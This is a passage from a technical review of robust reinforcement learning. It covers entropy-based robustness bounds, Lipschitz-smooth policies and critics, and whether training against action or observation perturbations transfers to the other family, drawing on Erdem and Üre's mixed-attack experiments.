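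At this budget, the adversary cannot lower both rewards at once. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers feedback that overrates the agent's favourite action and underrates the alternatives, as long as the error stays within the set.

Eysenbach and Levine also report the surprising result that, for a fixed reward, a higher temperature shrinks the set. This comes from setting $\kappa=0$, which leaves only rewards at least as high as the training reward for every action. A higher temperature enlarges the set if $\kappa$ is just large enough to include the training reward.

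### The dynamics theorem

The dynamics result requires positive rewards and a different training objective. To do well on $r$ under changed dynamics, the agent should train on a pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(s'\mid s,a)$$

The logarithm makes low rewards count more heavily. The second term favours places where the next state is already random. The adversary then picks a transition function $\tilde p$ from

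$$\tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)=\Big\{\tilde p:\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\Big]\le\kappa\Big\}$$

where $p$ is the normal transition function. The ratio is large when $\tilde p$ makes a normally common transition rare. The guarantee is

$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\ \ge\ T\,e^{\,J_1(\pi;\bar r)-\kappa}$$

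The published bound again omits $\kappa$, and this time the omission makes the bound wrong. Suppose a task has one state, one step and two actions that each give a reward of 10. For an agent that picks at random, the published formula gives a lower bound of 20, but no policy can get a return above 10, or 10.69 with the entropy bonus. The proof drops $\kappa$ when it replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty. With $\kappa$ restored, maximum-entropy training still maximises a lower bound on the robust return, but the bound is much weaker.

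In a task with 100 steps, two actions and deterministic transitions, $\kappa$ must be about 69 for the set to contain even the normal dynamics. If every step gives the same reward and the policy's average entropy is 0.5, the guarantee is then about four billionths of the normal return.

The theorem also covers some action perturbations, since randomly taking over the agent's actions is equivalent to changing the dynamics. If an adversary takes over with probability 0.1 at each of 100 steps, and the reward depends only on the state, extending the guarantee to this adversary multiplies it by $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. But when rewards are positive, any policy keeps at least that share of its return, because $0.9^{100}$ is the probability that the adversary never acts.

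The set of perturbations doesn't match the changes that engineers worry about most, either. In Eysenbach and Levine's example with Gaussian noise, an adversary that shifts the next state must also make it noisier, because a shift alone has an infinite penalty. A heavier crate shifts the robot's motion without adding noise, so the set excludes this change.

Ordinary maximum-entropy training uses $r$ and not $\bar r$, and the paper stresses that the dynamics guarantee does not then apply to $r$.

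### Entropy in experiments

The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Eysenbach and Levine mostly used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm. In one task, a simulated arm pushed a puck to a goal, and after 20 steps the experimenters moved the puck in a random direction. The agents, each trained at a different temperature, all did well when the puck was not moved, but only the one with the highest temperature withstood larger displacements.

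In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the worst position of the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy agents both succeeded nearly every time when the hole shifted slightly. Only the maximum-entropy agent solved the task at shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither agent solved it at larger shifts.

They also changed the body masses of three simulated walking robots. Agents trained with a high temperature did at least as well as those trained with Tessler and colleagues' action-robust methods, though those methods used an older learning algorithm. With larger networks, one of those methods, PR-MDP, did best on Hopper with heavy bodies.

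These three experiments all belong to the dynamics family. A fourth, in which a robot presses a button, belongs to the observation family. The main text describes moving the box that holds the button, but according to the appendix, the experimenters altered the observations so that the button only appeared to have moved. The maximum-entropy agent again did better than the ordinary one, though the test used only ten episodes and a constant offset, which is one of the milder observation attacks.

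The reward experiment is the least informative. It scored agents on the worst reward in the set, $r-\log\pi$, whose expected total is the return plus the entropy. Maximum-entropy training maximises this same quantity, apart from the temperature, so it was almost guaranteed to score higher than ordinary training. None of the experiments disturbed the agent's actions.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten PPO agents at each of five entropy temperatures, including zero, to control two chaotic systems, and then added Gaussian noise to the observations. On the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, raising the temperature kept reducing the damage from noise. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, raising it helped up to an intermediate value, but the highest temperature made the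 damage worse.

The entropy bonus fell to zero after a quarter of training, so its benefit continued after the bonus was gone. The product of the policy network's layer weight norms, which limits how steep the policy can be, followed the same pattern as the damage. This suggests that entropy protects against observation noise partly by making the policy smoother.

### Penalties as uncertainty sets

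The entropy bonus is one example of a regulariser, a term in the training objective that favours some solutions over others. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) shows that policies trained with such terms are optimal against a worst-case reward. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, worked out which penalty goes with which uncertainty set. Let the rewards in each state vary within a ball of radius $\rho_r$, and the transition function within a ball of radius $\rho_P$. The worst-case value $v$ of a policy then satisfies

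$$v(s)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big]}_{\text{normal value}}-\rho_r\|\pi_s\|-\gamma\,\rho_P\,\|v\|\,\|\pi_s\|$$

where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities in state $s$. Its norm is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and 0.71 for a coin flip between two actions, so both penalties favour randomness. The reward penalty depends only on the policy. The transition penalty also depends on the value function, so regularising the policy alone does not cover changed dynamics.

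Derman and colleagues derive a set of reward perturbations for the entropy bonus, in which the adversary must raise the reward of every action by at least $\log(1/\pi(a\mid s))$. This is the $\kappa=0$ case above, where no reward can fall. They also criticise Eysenbach and Levine for analysing rewards and dynamics separately, which leaves open how robust the policy is when both change.

Their own equivalence is exact but also limited. Their convergence proof requires $\rho_P$ to be less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal S|})$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 states, that is about 0.001. The ball also includes "transition functions" whose probabilities do not sum to 1, so the penalty stays positive even when every state has the same value and no real change in the dynamics could do harm.

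On a five-by-five grid, the penalty formula gave the same values as a direct worst-case calculation, in 0.02 seconds instead of 54.8. This confirms the algebra and the speedup but does not measure transfer. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker extended the duality to continuous control by penalising how strongly the value of the next state depends on physical parameters. They tested their agents in simulation with altered physical parameters and on a real four-legged robot, so their evidence covers only changes in dynamics.

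### What one small error costs

We can use calculus to see more directly which property should help against which family. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a deterministic policy $\pi$ afterwards, so that $V(s)=Q(s,\pi(s))$. Suppose a small disturbance occurs at only one step.

An observation error $\delta$ changes the action by about $\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial s}\delta$, and the return changes by the slope of $Q$ times this amount. The other two cases need one step less:

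| Disturbance | Change in return, to first order | What keeps it small |
|---|---|---|
| Observation error $\delta$ | $\nabla_aQ^\top\,\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial s}\,\delta$ | A smooth policy, or a $Q$ that is flat in the action |
| Action error $\eta$ | $\nabla_aQ^\top\,\eta$ | A $Q$ that is flat in the action |
| Next state displaced by $\xi$ | $\gamma\,\nabla V(s')^\top\xi$ | A flat $V$ |

False rewards have no row because a finished policy does not use rewards to choose actions.

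A smooth policy therefore helps only against observation errors. A flat value function should help more widely. If the next state is $s'=f(s,a)$, then

$$\nabla_aQ=\nabla_a r+\gamma\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla V(s')$$

A small slope of $V$ thus also limits how much return the agent loses to action errors, as long as the immediate reward does not depend steeply on the action. By the first row of the table, it also limits the loss from observation errors.

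If the policy picks the best action and that action lies strictly inside the allowed range, the slope $\nabla_aQ$ is zero, so the first two losses depend on curvature. With $H=-\nabla_a^2Q$, the loss from an action error $\eta$ is about $\frac12\eta^\top H\eta$, and the loss from an observation error $\delta$ is the same expression with $\eta=\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial s}\delta$. Halving a small action error therefore quarters the loss, whereas the loss from a displaced next state remains proportional to the displacement.

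Suppose the delivery robot's return falls by $4\eta^2$ when its command is off by $\eta$, its command changes by 2 for every metre of change in the sensor reading, and $V$ falls by 10 for every metre the robot is set back. With $\gamma=0.99$, a sensor error of 0.1 m lowers the return by $4\times0.2^2=0.16$, and a shove that sets the robot back 0.1 m lowers it by $0.99\times10\times0.1=0.99$. Halving the policy's slope reduces the loss from the sensor error to 0.04 but doesn't change the loss from the shove. Halving the slope of $V$ reduces the loss from the shove to about 0.5.

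The same calculation suggests a role for entropy. If training adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each component of the action, the average return falls by about $\frac12\sigma^2$ times the sum of the curvatures on the diagonal of $H$. An agent trained with this noise therefore does better by choosing actions where $Q$ has a broad peak, where errors in the action reduce the return less. Training with noise should therefore help against action and observation errors, which neither theorem addresses directly.

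The one-step calculation misses how a lasting disturbance accumulates and how the robot's later actions can correct it or make it worse. It also uses the true value function $V$, whereas a training penalty acts on the critic, the neural network that estimates $V$. Flattening the critic makes it underestimate the danger of a shove towards a staircase, and protects the robot only if it leads training to a better policy.

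### Tests of smooth policies

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) builds the limit on the policy's slope into the network, so the limit holds however the agent trains. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) uses a softer method, which penalises the largest change in the policy's output within a small distance of each observation.

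The first task was to swing up a pendulum and balance it. The best policy changes abruptly from full torque one way to full torque the other. Without disturbance, an unconstrained network scored −153 and one with a Lipschitz limit of 4 scored −157. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, or under an observation attack with a budget of 0.11, only the constrained policy could still hold the pendulum upright. Lowering the limit to 3 harmed performance, probably because no good policy for this task is that smooth.

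Their second task was the video game Pong, where a perfect score is 21. For each type of network, they trained four agents and looked for the smallest image perturbation that made the agent lose. They used three attacks: random noise, one that limited the total change to the image, and one that limited the change to each pixel.

| Network and Lipschitz limit | Clean score | Random noise | Total change | Change per pixel |
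|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation, 10 | −19.4 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation, 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Sandwich, 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |
| Sandwich, 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |

Spectral normalisation caps each layer separately, which makes the whole network much smoother than the stated limit requires. Sandwich layers keep the network closer to the limit and so constrain it less. With a limit of 10, they made the policy withstand attacks more than ten times as large in total and lowered its clean score by 0.6 points.

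These results are strong for the observation family, and they carried over from one type of image attack to another. Delays also act here as a kind of observation error, since the policy responds to an old reading. A smooth policy is predicted to give little direct protection against disturbed actions, altered masses or friction, or false rewards, but Barbara and colleagues did not test any of these.

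### Tests of smooth critics

Smoothing the value function should protect against more types of perturbation, but the main test of this covered only changes in dynamics. In *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined two changes to PPO. Their algorithm searches near each next state for the one with the lowest estimated value and trains the policy on that value. It also penalises the slope of the critic, which estimates the value function. They compared this algorithm with ordinary PPO and with a version that only did the search, but did not train an agent with the slope penalty alone.

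They tested each agent in 121 versions of its environment, with masses and friction scaled by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. For each distance from the normal setting, they recorded the lowest average return. The figures below come from agents with a search radius of 0.003:

| Task and setting | PPO | Search only | Search and smooth critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, normal | 498 | 498 | 498 |
| Cartpole, largest change | 223 | 333 | 357 |
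| Ant, normal | 6,340 | 5,998 | 6,985 |
| Ant, largest change | 4,005 | 3,764 | 4,223 |

On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, most of the gain came from the search. The smooth critic added only 24 points, and with a search radius of 0.005 it reduced the worst return from 318 to 143, below that of ordinary PPO. On Ant, the full method beat PPO by 645 points in the normal environment and by 219 under the largest change. The smooth critic seems to have produced a better walker overall, so the higher return under changed dynamics is weak evidence of added robustness.

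The critic's clearest benefit was stable training. With a search radius of 0.01, the search-only agent hardly learned to walk and scored 181 in the normal environment, while the agent with the smooth critic scored 3,076.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, in simulation. They report that their method beat PPO in seven of eight comparisons, but this count uses whichever penalty weight did best in each one. With the single weight they used on the real robot, the method won six of eight and lost to PPO in both gaits when the changes were largest. In six tests with the real robot carrying an extra 2 or 4 kg, their method made it move more smoothly every time but follow the commanded speed better in only three.

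The strongest penalty cut the critic's estimated local slope by 97% and the policy's by 28%. By the first-order argument, the smoother policy should react somewhat less to sensor errors, but this study included no attacks on the sensors, commands or rewards.

### Flatness in the policy's parameters

In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) tested a related property across three families. They trained agents towards a flat maximum, where small changes to the policy network's weights barely reduce the return. If small weight changes can shift the action in any direction, then small action errors must also barely reduce the return.

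*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result for Gaussian policies with fixed variance. If the return is flat for weight changes up to size $E$, it is also flat for action errors up to a size of at most about $\|J\|E$, where $J$ measures how strongly the action responds to the weights. The size guaranteed in every direction can be much smaller, because it depends on the direction in which the action responds least.

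Lee and Yoon report consistent benefits under disturbed actions, changed transition dynamics and changed reward functions. They also find that robustness to action errors improves robustness to the other two, which is the kind of transfer expected from this approach. The argument is weaker for observation errors, because a policy whose actions change sharply with its observations can turn small observation errors into large action errors.

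## The case that robustness is specific to the family trained on

Smoothness protects a policy from false sensor readings, but it also slows the policy's response when something really has moved the robot. A defence against one family of perturbations can therefore make an agent more vulnerable to another. This is the main reason to expect an agent to become robust only to the family it trained on.

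### Two kinds of noise, two best controllers

Suppose the delivery robot has reached the loading bay and must hold its position. Let $s$ be its distance from the mark. At each step, the sensor adds noise $n$ to the distance, the robot commands a correction $a=-k(s+n)$, and the motor adds noise $d$ to that command. The gain $k$ is the share of the reported error that the robot tries to remove at once. Its next position is

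$$s'=s+a+d=(1-k)\,s-k\,n+d$$

Both noises have mean zero and are independent of each other and from one step to the next. Once the robot's position has settled into a steady pattern, its variance $V$ is the same before and after each step, so $V=(1-k)^2V+k^2\sigma_n^2+\sigma_d^2$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V=\frac{k^2\sigma_n^2+\sigma_d^2}{k(2-k)}$$

where $\sigma_n^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$ are the variances of the sensor and action noise, and $k$ lies between 0 and 2. The table shows $V$ when each noise that is present has variance 1.

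| Gain | Action noise only | Sensor noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $k=0.2$ | 2.78 | 0.11 | 2.89 |
| $k=0.618$ | 1.17 | 0.45 | 1.618 |

With a gain of 1, the robot corrects the whole reported error in one step. No other gain handles action noise better, but when the sensor is noisy, the robot responds fully to every false reading. With a gain of 0.2, it effectively averages over many readings, so sensor errors mostly cancel, but motor errors accumulate because the robot corrects them slowly.

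When both noises are present, the best gain is 0.618. When only one is present, this gain does worse than the gain tuned for that noise, but much better than the gain tuned for the other.

If an undefended robot had a gain of 0.5, its variance would be 1.33 under action noise and 0.33 under sensor noise. Taking $-V$ as the return, transfer is −3 from action noise to sensor noise and −4.3 in the other direction. Both values are negative because each specialist does worse against the other noise than the undefended robot does.

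This is consistent with the earlier result that a guarantee against disturbed actions also covers observation errors. Sensor noise reaches the motor as $-kn$, so for a robot with a gain of 1 it is equivalent to action noise of the same size, and the variance is 1 in both cases. The guarantee carries over in full, but it is weak when another controller has a variance of 0.11. The two views partly disagree because one concerns the minimum performance an agent is guaranteed, while the other concerns how much it gains compared with an agent trained on the perturbation being tested.

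Memory could also reduce the trade-off. A robot that tracks how its errors behave could work out which noise is present and adjust its gain. But the trade-off remains when both noises are present. If they are Gaussian, no controller can achieve a variance below 1.618, with or without memory.

The example is only an illustration, with one state variable, one adjustable number and random noise in place of an adversary. A neural network has many thousands of weights and may be able to learn both skills, so experiments are needed to measure how much real agents specialise.

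### Agents trained on one family and tested on the other

Erdem and Üre (2025), in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether robustness to disturbed actions implies robustness to false observations, and vice versa. They used three simulated tasks: swinging up and balancing a pendulum (PendulumSwingup), keeping a hinge turning with a robot finger (FingerSpin), and making a cheetah run as fast as it can (CheetahRun). Scores on each task range from 0 to 1,000.

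Every agent trained with PPO, and each training run was repeated with five random seeds. NR-PPO agents trained against a learned adversary that perturbs actions, and ATLA-PPO agents against one that perturbs observations. N-HYBRID-PPO and ASA-PPO agents trained against adversaries that perturb both. The comparison agents were either undefended or trained with random noise in both actions and observations.

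The adversary sees the true state but not the agent's weights or its chosen action. It perturbs the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ in different ways:

$$\tilde s_t=s_t\,(1+\kappa\,\bar a^{s}_t),\qquad \tilde a_t=a_t+\eta\,\bar a^{a}_t$$

The adversary's outputs $\bar a^{s}_t$ and $\bar a^{a}_t$ lie between −1 and 1, and the budgets $\kappa$ and $\eta$ each take five values from 0.05 to 0.25. With $\kappa=0.05$, a true distance of 2.0 m can become any reading from 1.9 to 2.1 m. A true reading of zero stays at zero, whereas the action attack can push even when the agent commands nothing. A budget of 0.05 therefore means something different in each family, and Erdem and Üre list a common scale as future work.

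Erdem's (2025) doctoral thesis on the same experiments, *Balancing Mixed Adversarial Perturbations*, reports cross-family results for all 25 pairs of action and observation budgets on each task. The percentages below compare the cross-trained agent with the matched agent under the same type of attack.

| Task | Observation-trained agent under action attack | Action-trained agent under observation attack |
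|---|---|---|
| PendulumSwingup | −16% to +72% | −83% to +220% |
| FingerSpin | −51% to +28% | −99% to +422% |
| CheetahRun | −14% to 0% | Mostly −30% to −94% |

The journal article's text describes these percentages as changes from the agent's score against its own training adversary, but the caption describes them as relative to the matched agent. Only the caption's description fits the numbers. The action-trained pendulum agents scored at least 488 against action attacks, so a 220% rise from their own score would put them above 1,500, when the maximum score is 1,000.

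Erdem and Üre conclude that robustness does not transfer in either direction, but their evidence is much stronger for one direction than the other.

Under action attacks, the observation-trained agents usually scored close to the action-trained agents, but the undefended agents also did well, so the close scores may not reflect transfer. On CheetahRun, the undefended agent scored 850 under the most damaging action attack, and the action-trained agents scored between 827 and 876. Because action training made almost no difference, the attacks on this task were too weak to test whether observation training protects against disturbed actions.

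Under observation attacks, the action-trained agents mostly did far worse than the matched ones. On FingerSpin, they fell short in 23 of the 25 pairs, usually by more than three-quarters. The percentages leave out the undefended agent, but they still limit how much protection can have carried over. Let $c$, $m$ and $u$ be the scores of the cross-trained, matched and undefended agents under the same attack. If the matched agent beats the other two and no score is negative, then

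$$T=\frac{c-u}{m-u}\le\frac{c}{m}$$

A shortfall of 85% therefore means a transfer of at most 0.15, whatever the undefended agent scored. This is good evidence that action training gives little protection against false observations on FingerSpin and CheetahRun.

The results on PendulumSwingup are less clear, because the action-trained agents did at least as well as the matched ones in about a third of the pairs. The largest gains in the table mostly reflect how poorly the matched agents did. A rise of 422% is possible only if the matched agent scored below 192, so its training had more or less failed. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains that this can happen because perturbations compound over an episode, and an attack that is too aggressive can leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

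### Single-family agents under mixed attacks

Erdem and Üre also tested the agents under mixed attacks, using two types of adversary. The naive type outputs a single vector containing both the observation and action perturbations. It learned to attack mainly the observations.

ASA-PPO (for "action and state-adversarial") is named after its balanced adversary, which has two output heads. Shared layers first process the true state. One head sets the observation errors and passes them to the second head, which sets the push on the action. The adversary can therefore fit the push to the false reading. For example, if the false reading places the robot farther from the bay than it is, the robot's command will already be too strong, and the adversary can add forward force to it.

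The training algorithm also averages the two heads' log-probabilities and entropies, so that both have equal weight in each update. Erdem and Üre did not test the link and the averaging separately, so it's unclear which produces the balance. They report that standard penalties on the adversary did not work in preliminary trials.

The table gives mean scores over 20 episodes. Both budgets are 0.05 on PendulumSwingup and FingerSpin, and 0.10 on CheetahRun. The columns show what each agent trained against.

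| Task and test | Random noise | Action (NR-PPO) | Observation (ATLA-PPO) | Naive mixed (N-HYBRID-PPO) | Balanced mixed (ASA-PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PendulumSwingup, no attack | 760 | 930 | 929 | 926 | 932 |
| PendulumSwingup, naive | 734 | 197 | 913 | 920 | – |
| PendulumSwingup, balanced | 193 | 793 | 441 | – | 922 |
| FingerSpin, no attack | 873 | 917 | 975 | 961 | 886 |
| FingerSpin, naive | 249 | 31 | 486 | 877 | – |
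| FingerSpin, balanced | 15 | 17 | 12 | – | 798 |
| CheetahRun, no attack | 827 | 921 | 909 | 906 | 908 |
| CheetahRun, naive | 731 | 593 | 787 | 906 | – |
| CheetahRun, balanced | 518 | 880 | 720 | – | 915 |

Without an attack, the undefended agents scored 933, 931 and 919 on the three tasks. Adversarial training reduced these scores only slightly, and the largest drop was ASA-PPO's 45 points on FingerSpin. Training on both families lowered clean return less than the controller example might have suggested, but these networks have far more adjustable parameters than a controller with a single gain.

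On PendulumSwingup, the ranking of the two specialists depends on the attacker. Against the naive attacker, which concentrates on observations, the observation-trained agent scored 913 and the action-trained agent scored 197. Against the balanced attacker, the action-trained agent scored 793 and the observation-trained agent scored 441. The ranking also reverses on CheetahRun, with smaller gaps. We would expect this reversal if each agent had learned to handle only the perturbation family it was trained on. The reversal also means that a single mixed attack cannot establish which specialist is more robust.

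Scores on PendulumSwingup vary widely between episodes. The action-trained agent's mean of 197 has a standard deviation of 394, twice the mean. Four near-perfect episodes and 16 scores of zero would produce exactly these figures, which suggests that the pendulum usually either stays up or never gets upright. The standard error of such a mean is about 88 points, so the selection of test episodes does not explain the gap of 716 points. The gap of 352 points under the balanced attack is also more than three times its standard error.

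However, each score comes from one agent, the median performer of the five that Erdem and Üre trained. Five is a small number for PendulumSwingup and FingerSpin, where training results vary a lot. Each of the original ATLA results was based on 21 agents.

The most extreme result is on FingerSpin, where both specialists fell to scores of 17 and 12 under the balanced attack, while ASA-PPO scored 798. The agent trained with random noise from both families scored 15, so exposure to both was not enough without an adversary that searched for weaknesses.

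These results are weaker evidence about transfer than the single-family tests. A mixed attack includes the family that a specialist never trained on. That family alone can make the specialist fail, and the scores don't separate the damage done by each family. The results do show that neither kind of single-family training is enough in general.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attackers

The specialists in the table faced an unfamiliar attacker as well as an unfamiliar family. Erdem and Üre write that they replaced the training adversaries with mixed ones, and they don't describe retraining an attacker against each agent. ASA-PPO and N-HYBRID-PPO each faced the kind of attacker it had trained against. The table has gaps because no results were reported for either agent against the other's attacker.

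This matters because an agent can learn to counter one particular opponent. Erdem and Üre cite earlier work in which agents trained against a learned opponent failed when a different one replaced it. Some of the apparent specialisation to a family could therefore be specialisation to an attacker. A useful control would test the action-trained agent against a new action adversary that has the same budget and is trained from scratch. If the agent's score also fell sharply in that test, the change of family would not explain the drop.

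The scores of the mixed-trained agents suggest that familiarity played a part. This table shows how they did when the attacker could perturb only one family:

| Task | Attack | N-HYBRID-PPO | ASA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PendulumSwingup | Action only | 921 | 922 |
| PendulumSwingup | Observation only | 679 | 932 |
| FingerSpin | Action only | 817 | 875 |
| FingerSpin | Observation only | 806 | 833 |
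| CheetahRun | Action only | 855 | 890 |
| CheetahRun | Observation only | 833 | 868 |

A mixed attacker can choose to perturb only actions or only observations, so at the same budgets the best mixed attack must lower the score at least as much as the best attack on either family. Yet some reported scores were higher under the mixed attack than under an attack on one family. On CheetahRun, N-HYBRID-PPO scored 906 under its own mixed attack, but 855 when the attacker could perturb only its actions and 833 when it could perturb only its observations. On PendulumSwingup, it scored 920 under the mixed attack, 921 under the action attack and 679 under the observation attack. ASA-PPO on CheetahRun scored 915 under its mixed attack and 868 under observation errors alone.

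The mixed attackers were therefore much weaker than the strongest possible attack on these agents. The scores of 920 and 915 are good results against attackers the agents had already faced in training, but their worst-case scores are lower.

A new attacker trained against each finished agent would give a better estimate of the worst case. In *ATLA robust RL*, the code release for their method, Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend using learned adversaries to evaluate later defences. If the tester kept the worst result for each agent, a new attacker could not raise the specialists' scores, so their failures would stand. The mixed-trained agents' lead is less certain. ASA-PPO's lowest reported scores under any attack are 922, 798 and 868 on the three tasks. The first two are higher than both specialists' scores under the balanced attack. On the third task, CheetahRun, the action-trained agent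 scored slightly higher under that attack, at 880, although it did badly under observation attacks.

The mixed-trained agents also trained against a larger total budget. A specialist with $\kappa=0.05$ trained against one disturbance of that size, while a mixed-trained agent faced the same disturbance plus another on its actions. Erdem acknowledges this difference when comparing attacks, where it helps explain why mixed attacks hurt undefended agents most. Comparing agents at equal damage, or giving each specialist a range of larger budgets, would separate the effect of training on two families from that of training against a stronger opponent.

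Even within one family, robustness can depend on how the disturbances arise. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trained agents on recorded data, then continued training them with disturbed actions. Agents trained against adversarial disturbances kept much of their performance under random ones, scoring 89.3 on Hopper. But the paper concludes from its results that robustness still depended partly on the type of disturbance used in training. A failed cross-family test is stronger evidence that robustness is specific to a family when the same agent has passed a test against unfamiliar disturbances within its own family.

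### Changed masses and damping

Erdem and Üre also tested the agents without an adversary by changing the physics. They scaled masses on PendulumSwingup and CheetahRun, and damping (resistance to motion in the joints) on FingerSpin, from a quarter to twice the normal value. All methods did about equally well at the normal setting. The mixed-trained agents performed moderately well under mild changes but lost more performance than the single-family agents at the extremes.

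The paper calls adversarial robustness and robustness to changed physics "orthogonal", which would mean that training for one does not affect the other. But agents trained on two families of perturbation seem to have been more sensitive to extreme changes in a third than agents trained on one. The paper suggests that the larger combined budget made the agents concentrate on adversarial disturbances at the expense of adapting to new dynamics, but it does not test this by training mixed agents with smaller budgets.

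The position-holding robot also shows why a change in dynamics can place yet another requirement on a controller. If the robot's load becomes so light that each command moves it four times as far, its effective gain quadruples. A gain of 0.2 becomes 0.8, which is still safe, but gains of 0.618 and 1 become 2.47 and 4. Both exceed the limit of 2, so the robot overshoots further at every step. In this example, a controller good at ignoring sensor noise also tolerates a light load, while one good at correcting motor errors does not. However, the compromise falls between the two specialists, so the example can't explain why the mixed-trained agents did worse than both.

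The range of changes was also very wide compared with the training budgets. By the earlier point-mass calculation, an action adversary with a budget of 0.05 can imitate only masses within about 5% of normal. Doubling the mass or cutting it to a quarter is far beyond what action training at this budget could guarantee. The extreme results therefore don't show whether protection carries over for the small changes that the theory covers.

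### Teams under a joint attack

Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, tested single-family defences on cooperating agents in a simulated game where a team of predators chases prey. SAJA (state-action joint attack) first searches for small observation errors that will hurt the team, then for small changes to the actions the misled agents choose. Both searches follow the gradients of the agents' own networks, so the attacker needs full access to them. The attack is designed to lower the estimated return and to push actions away from their normal values, with nearly all the weight on the second.

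Guo and colleagues tested three defences. Two, PAAD and ATLA, train teams on false observations. In PAAD, one network picks a harmful target action, and a search finds an observation error that leads the agent to choose it. The third, M3DDPG, trains each agent on the assumption that its teammates will act harmfully. They conclude that existing defences cannot withstand the joint attack.

These are the mean team rewards for three-agent teams when the attacker targeted all three agents:

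| Team | No attack | Observation only | Action only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 134.6 | 131.8 | 129.7 | 127.3 |
| PAAD (observation-trained) | 140.4 | 135.7 | 133.1 | 130.7 |
| ATLA (observation-trained) | 122.3 | 119.8 | 115.0 | 113.8 |
| M3DDPG (action-trained) | 136.3 | 136.5 | 129.5 | 127.4 |

The joint attack reduced the reward of these defended teams by about 7%. Across all defended teams, including those with six agents, the losses ranged from about 2% to 7%. By comparison, the standard deviation between episodes was around 70 points for the three-agent teams, more than half of their mean reward.

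The losses are real despite that spread. Each mean comes from 2,500 episodes, so its standard error is only about 1.4 points, and the PAAD team's loss of 9.7 points is well beyond sampling error. But a team that loses 7% under attack still performs nearly as well as before, and the attack changes the outcome of a typical chase far less than ordinary variation in the game does.

Guo and colleagues also argue that a well-defended team may be more vulnerable, because its better-trained networks give the attacker more accurate gradients. The undefended three-agent team lost 7.3 points and the defended ones lost 8.5 to 9.7. The largest difference between these losses is 2.4 points, with a standard error of nearly 3, so the data don't show that defended teams are either more or less vulnerable. The PAAD team also had the highest reward under every attack in the table except the observation-only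 one, where M3DDPG was less than a point ahead.

The results are even less informative about transfer, because the defences gave little protection in their own families. Under the action-only attack, the action-trained team lost 6.9 points, while the undefended team lost 4.9. One likely reason is that M3DDPG trained with an action budget of 0.001, while the attack used 0.05. M3DDPG also prepared agents for bad behaviour by teammates rather than interference with their own actions. Without a gain in the family trained on, we can't say what share of it carried over to another.

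The joint attack's advantage over single-family attacks also depends partly on its budget. In the main tests, it could use the full observation budget of 0.02 and the full action budget of 0.05 together. Guo and colleagues also tested attacks on an undefended three-agent team in which the two families shared a fixed total budget. A joint attack with a total of 0.06 did about as much damage as an action-only attack with 0.08, but no joint attack did more damage than an observation-only attack with a larger total. At least in this game, combining families was more efficient than attacking actions alone, but not more efficient than attacking observations alone.

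## The case for training one agent against several families

If protection against one family carries over poorly to another, the obvious remedy is to train the agent against every family it may face. Erdem and Üre trained agents against a mix of two families, and these agents performed well where most of their agents trained against a single family failed. But there is more than one way to combine families, and the choice affects which agent performs best.

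### Three objectives

Let $R_j(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the strongest attack through family $j$ within that family's budget. Training can aim for the best average over families, the best worst family, or the best return under a mixed attack:

$$\text{Average:}\quad \max_\pi\sum_j w_j\,R_j(\pi)$$

$$\text{Worst family:}\quad \max_\pi\min_j R_j(\pi)$$

$$\text{Mixed attack:}\quad \max_\pi\min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_m}J(\pi;\nu_1,\dots,\nu_m)$$

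The weights $w_j$ sum to 1. In the mixed objective, each adversary $\nu_j$ applies perturbations from its own family within its own budget, and all of them act in the same episode.

The average, weighted by how common each fault is, suits a fleet of robots that each develop one fault. The worst-family objective suits a designer who expects one fault but can't predict which. The mixed objective covers faults that occur together. It is the strictest of the three, because a policy's return under the strongest mixed attack is never higher than its worst single-family return.

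Suppose three delivery robots have these hypothetical scores:

| Robot | Sensor attack | Motor attack | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 200 | 150 |
| B | 600 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 450 | 450 | 400 |

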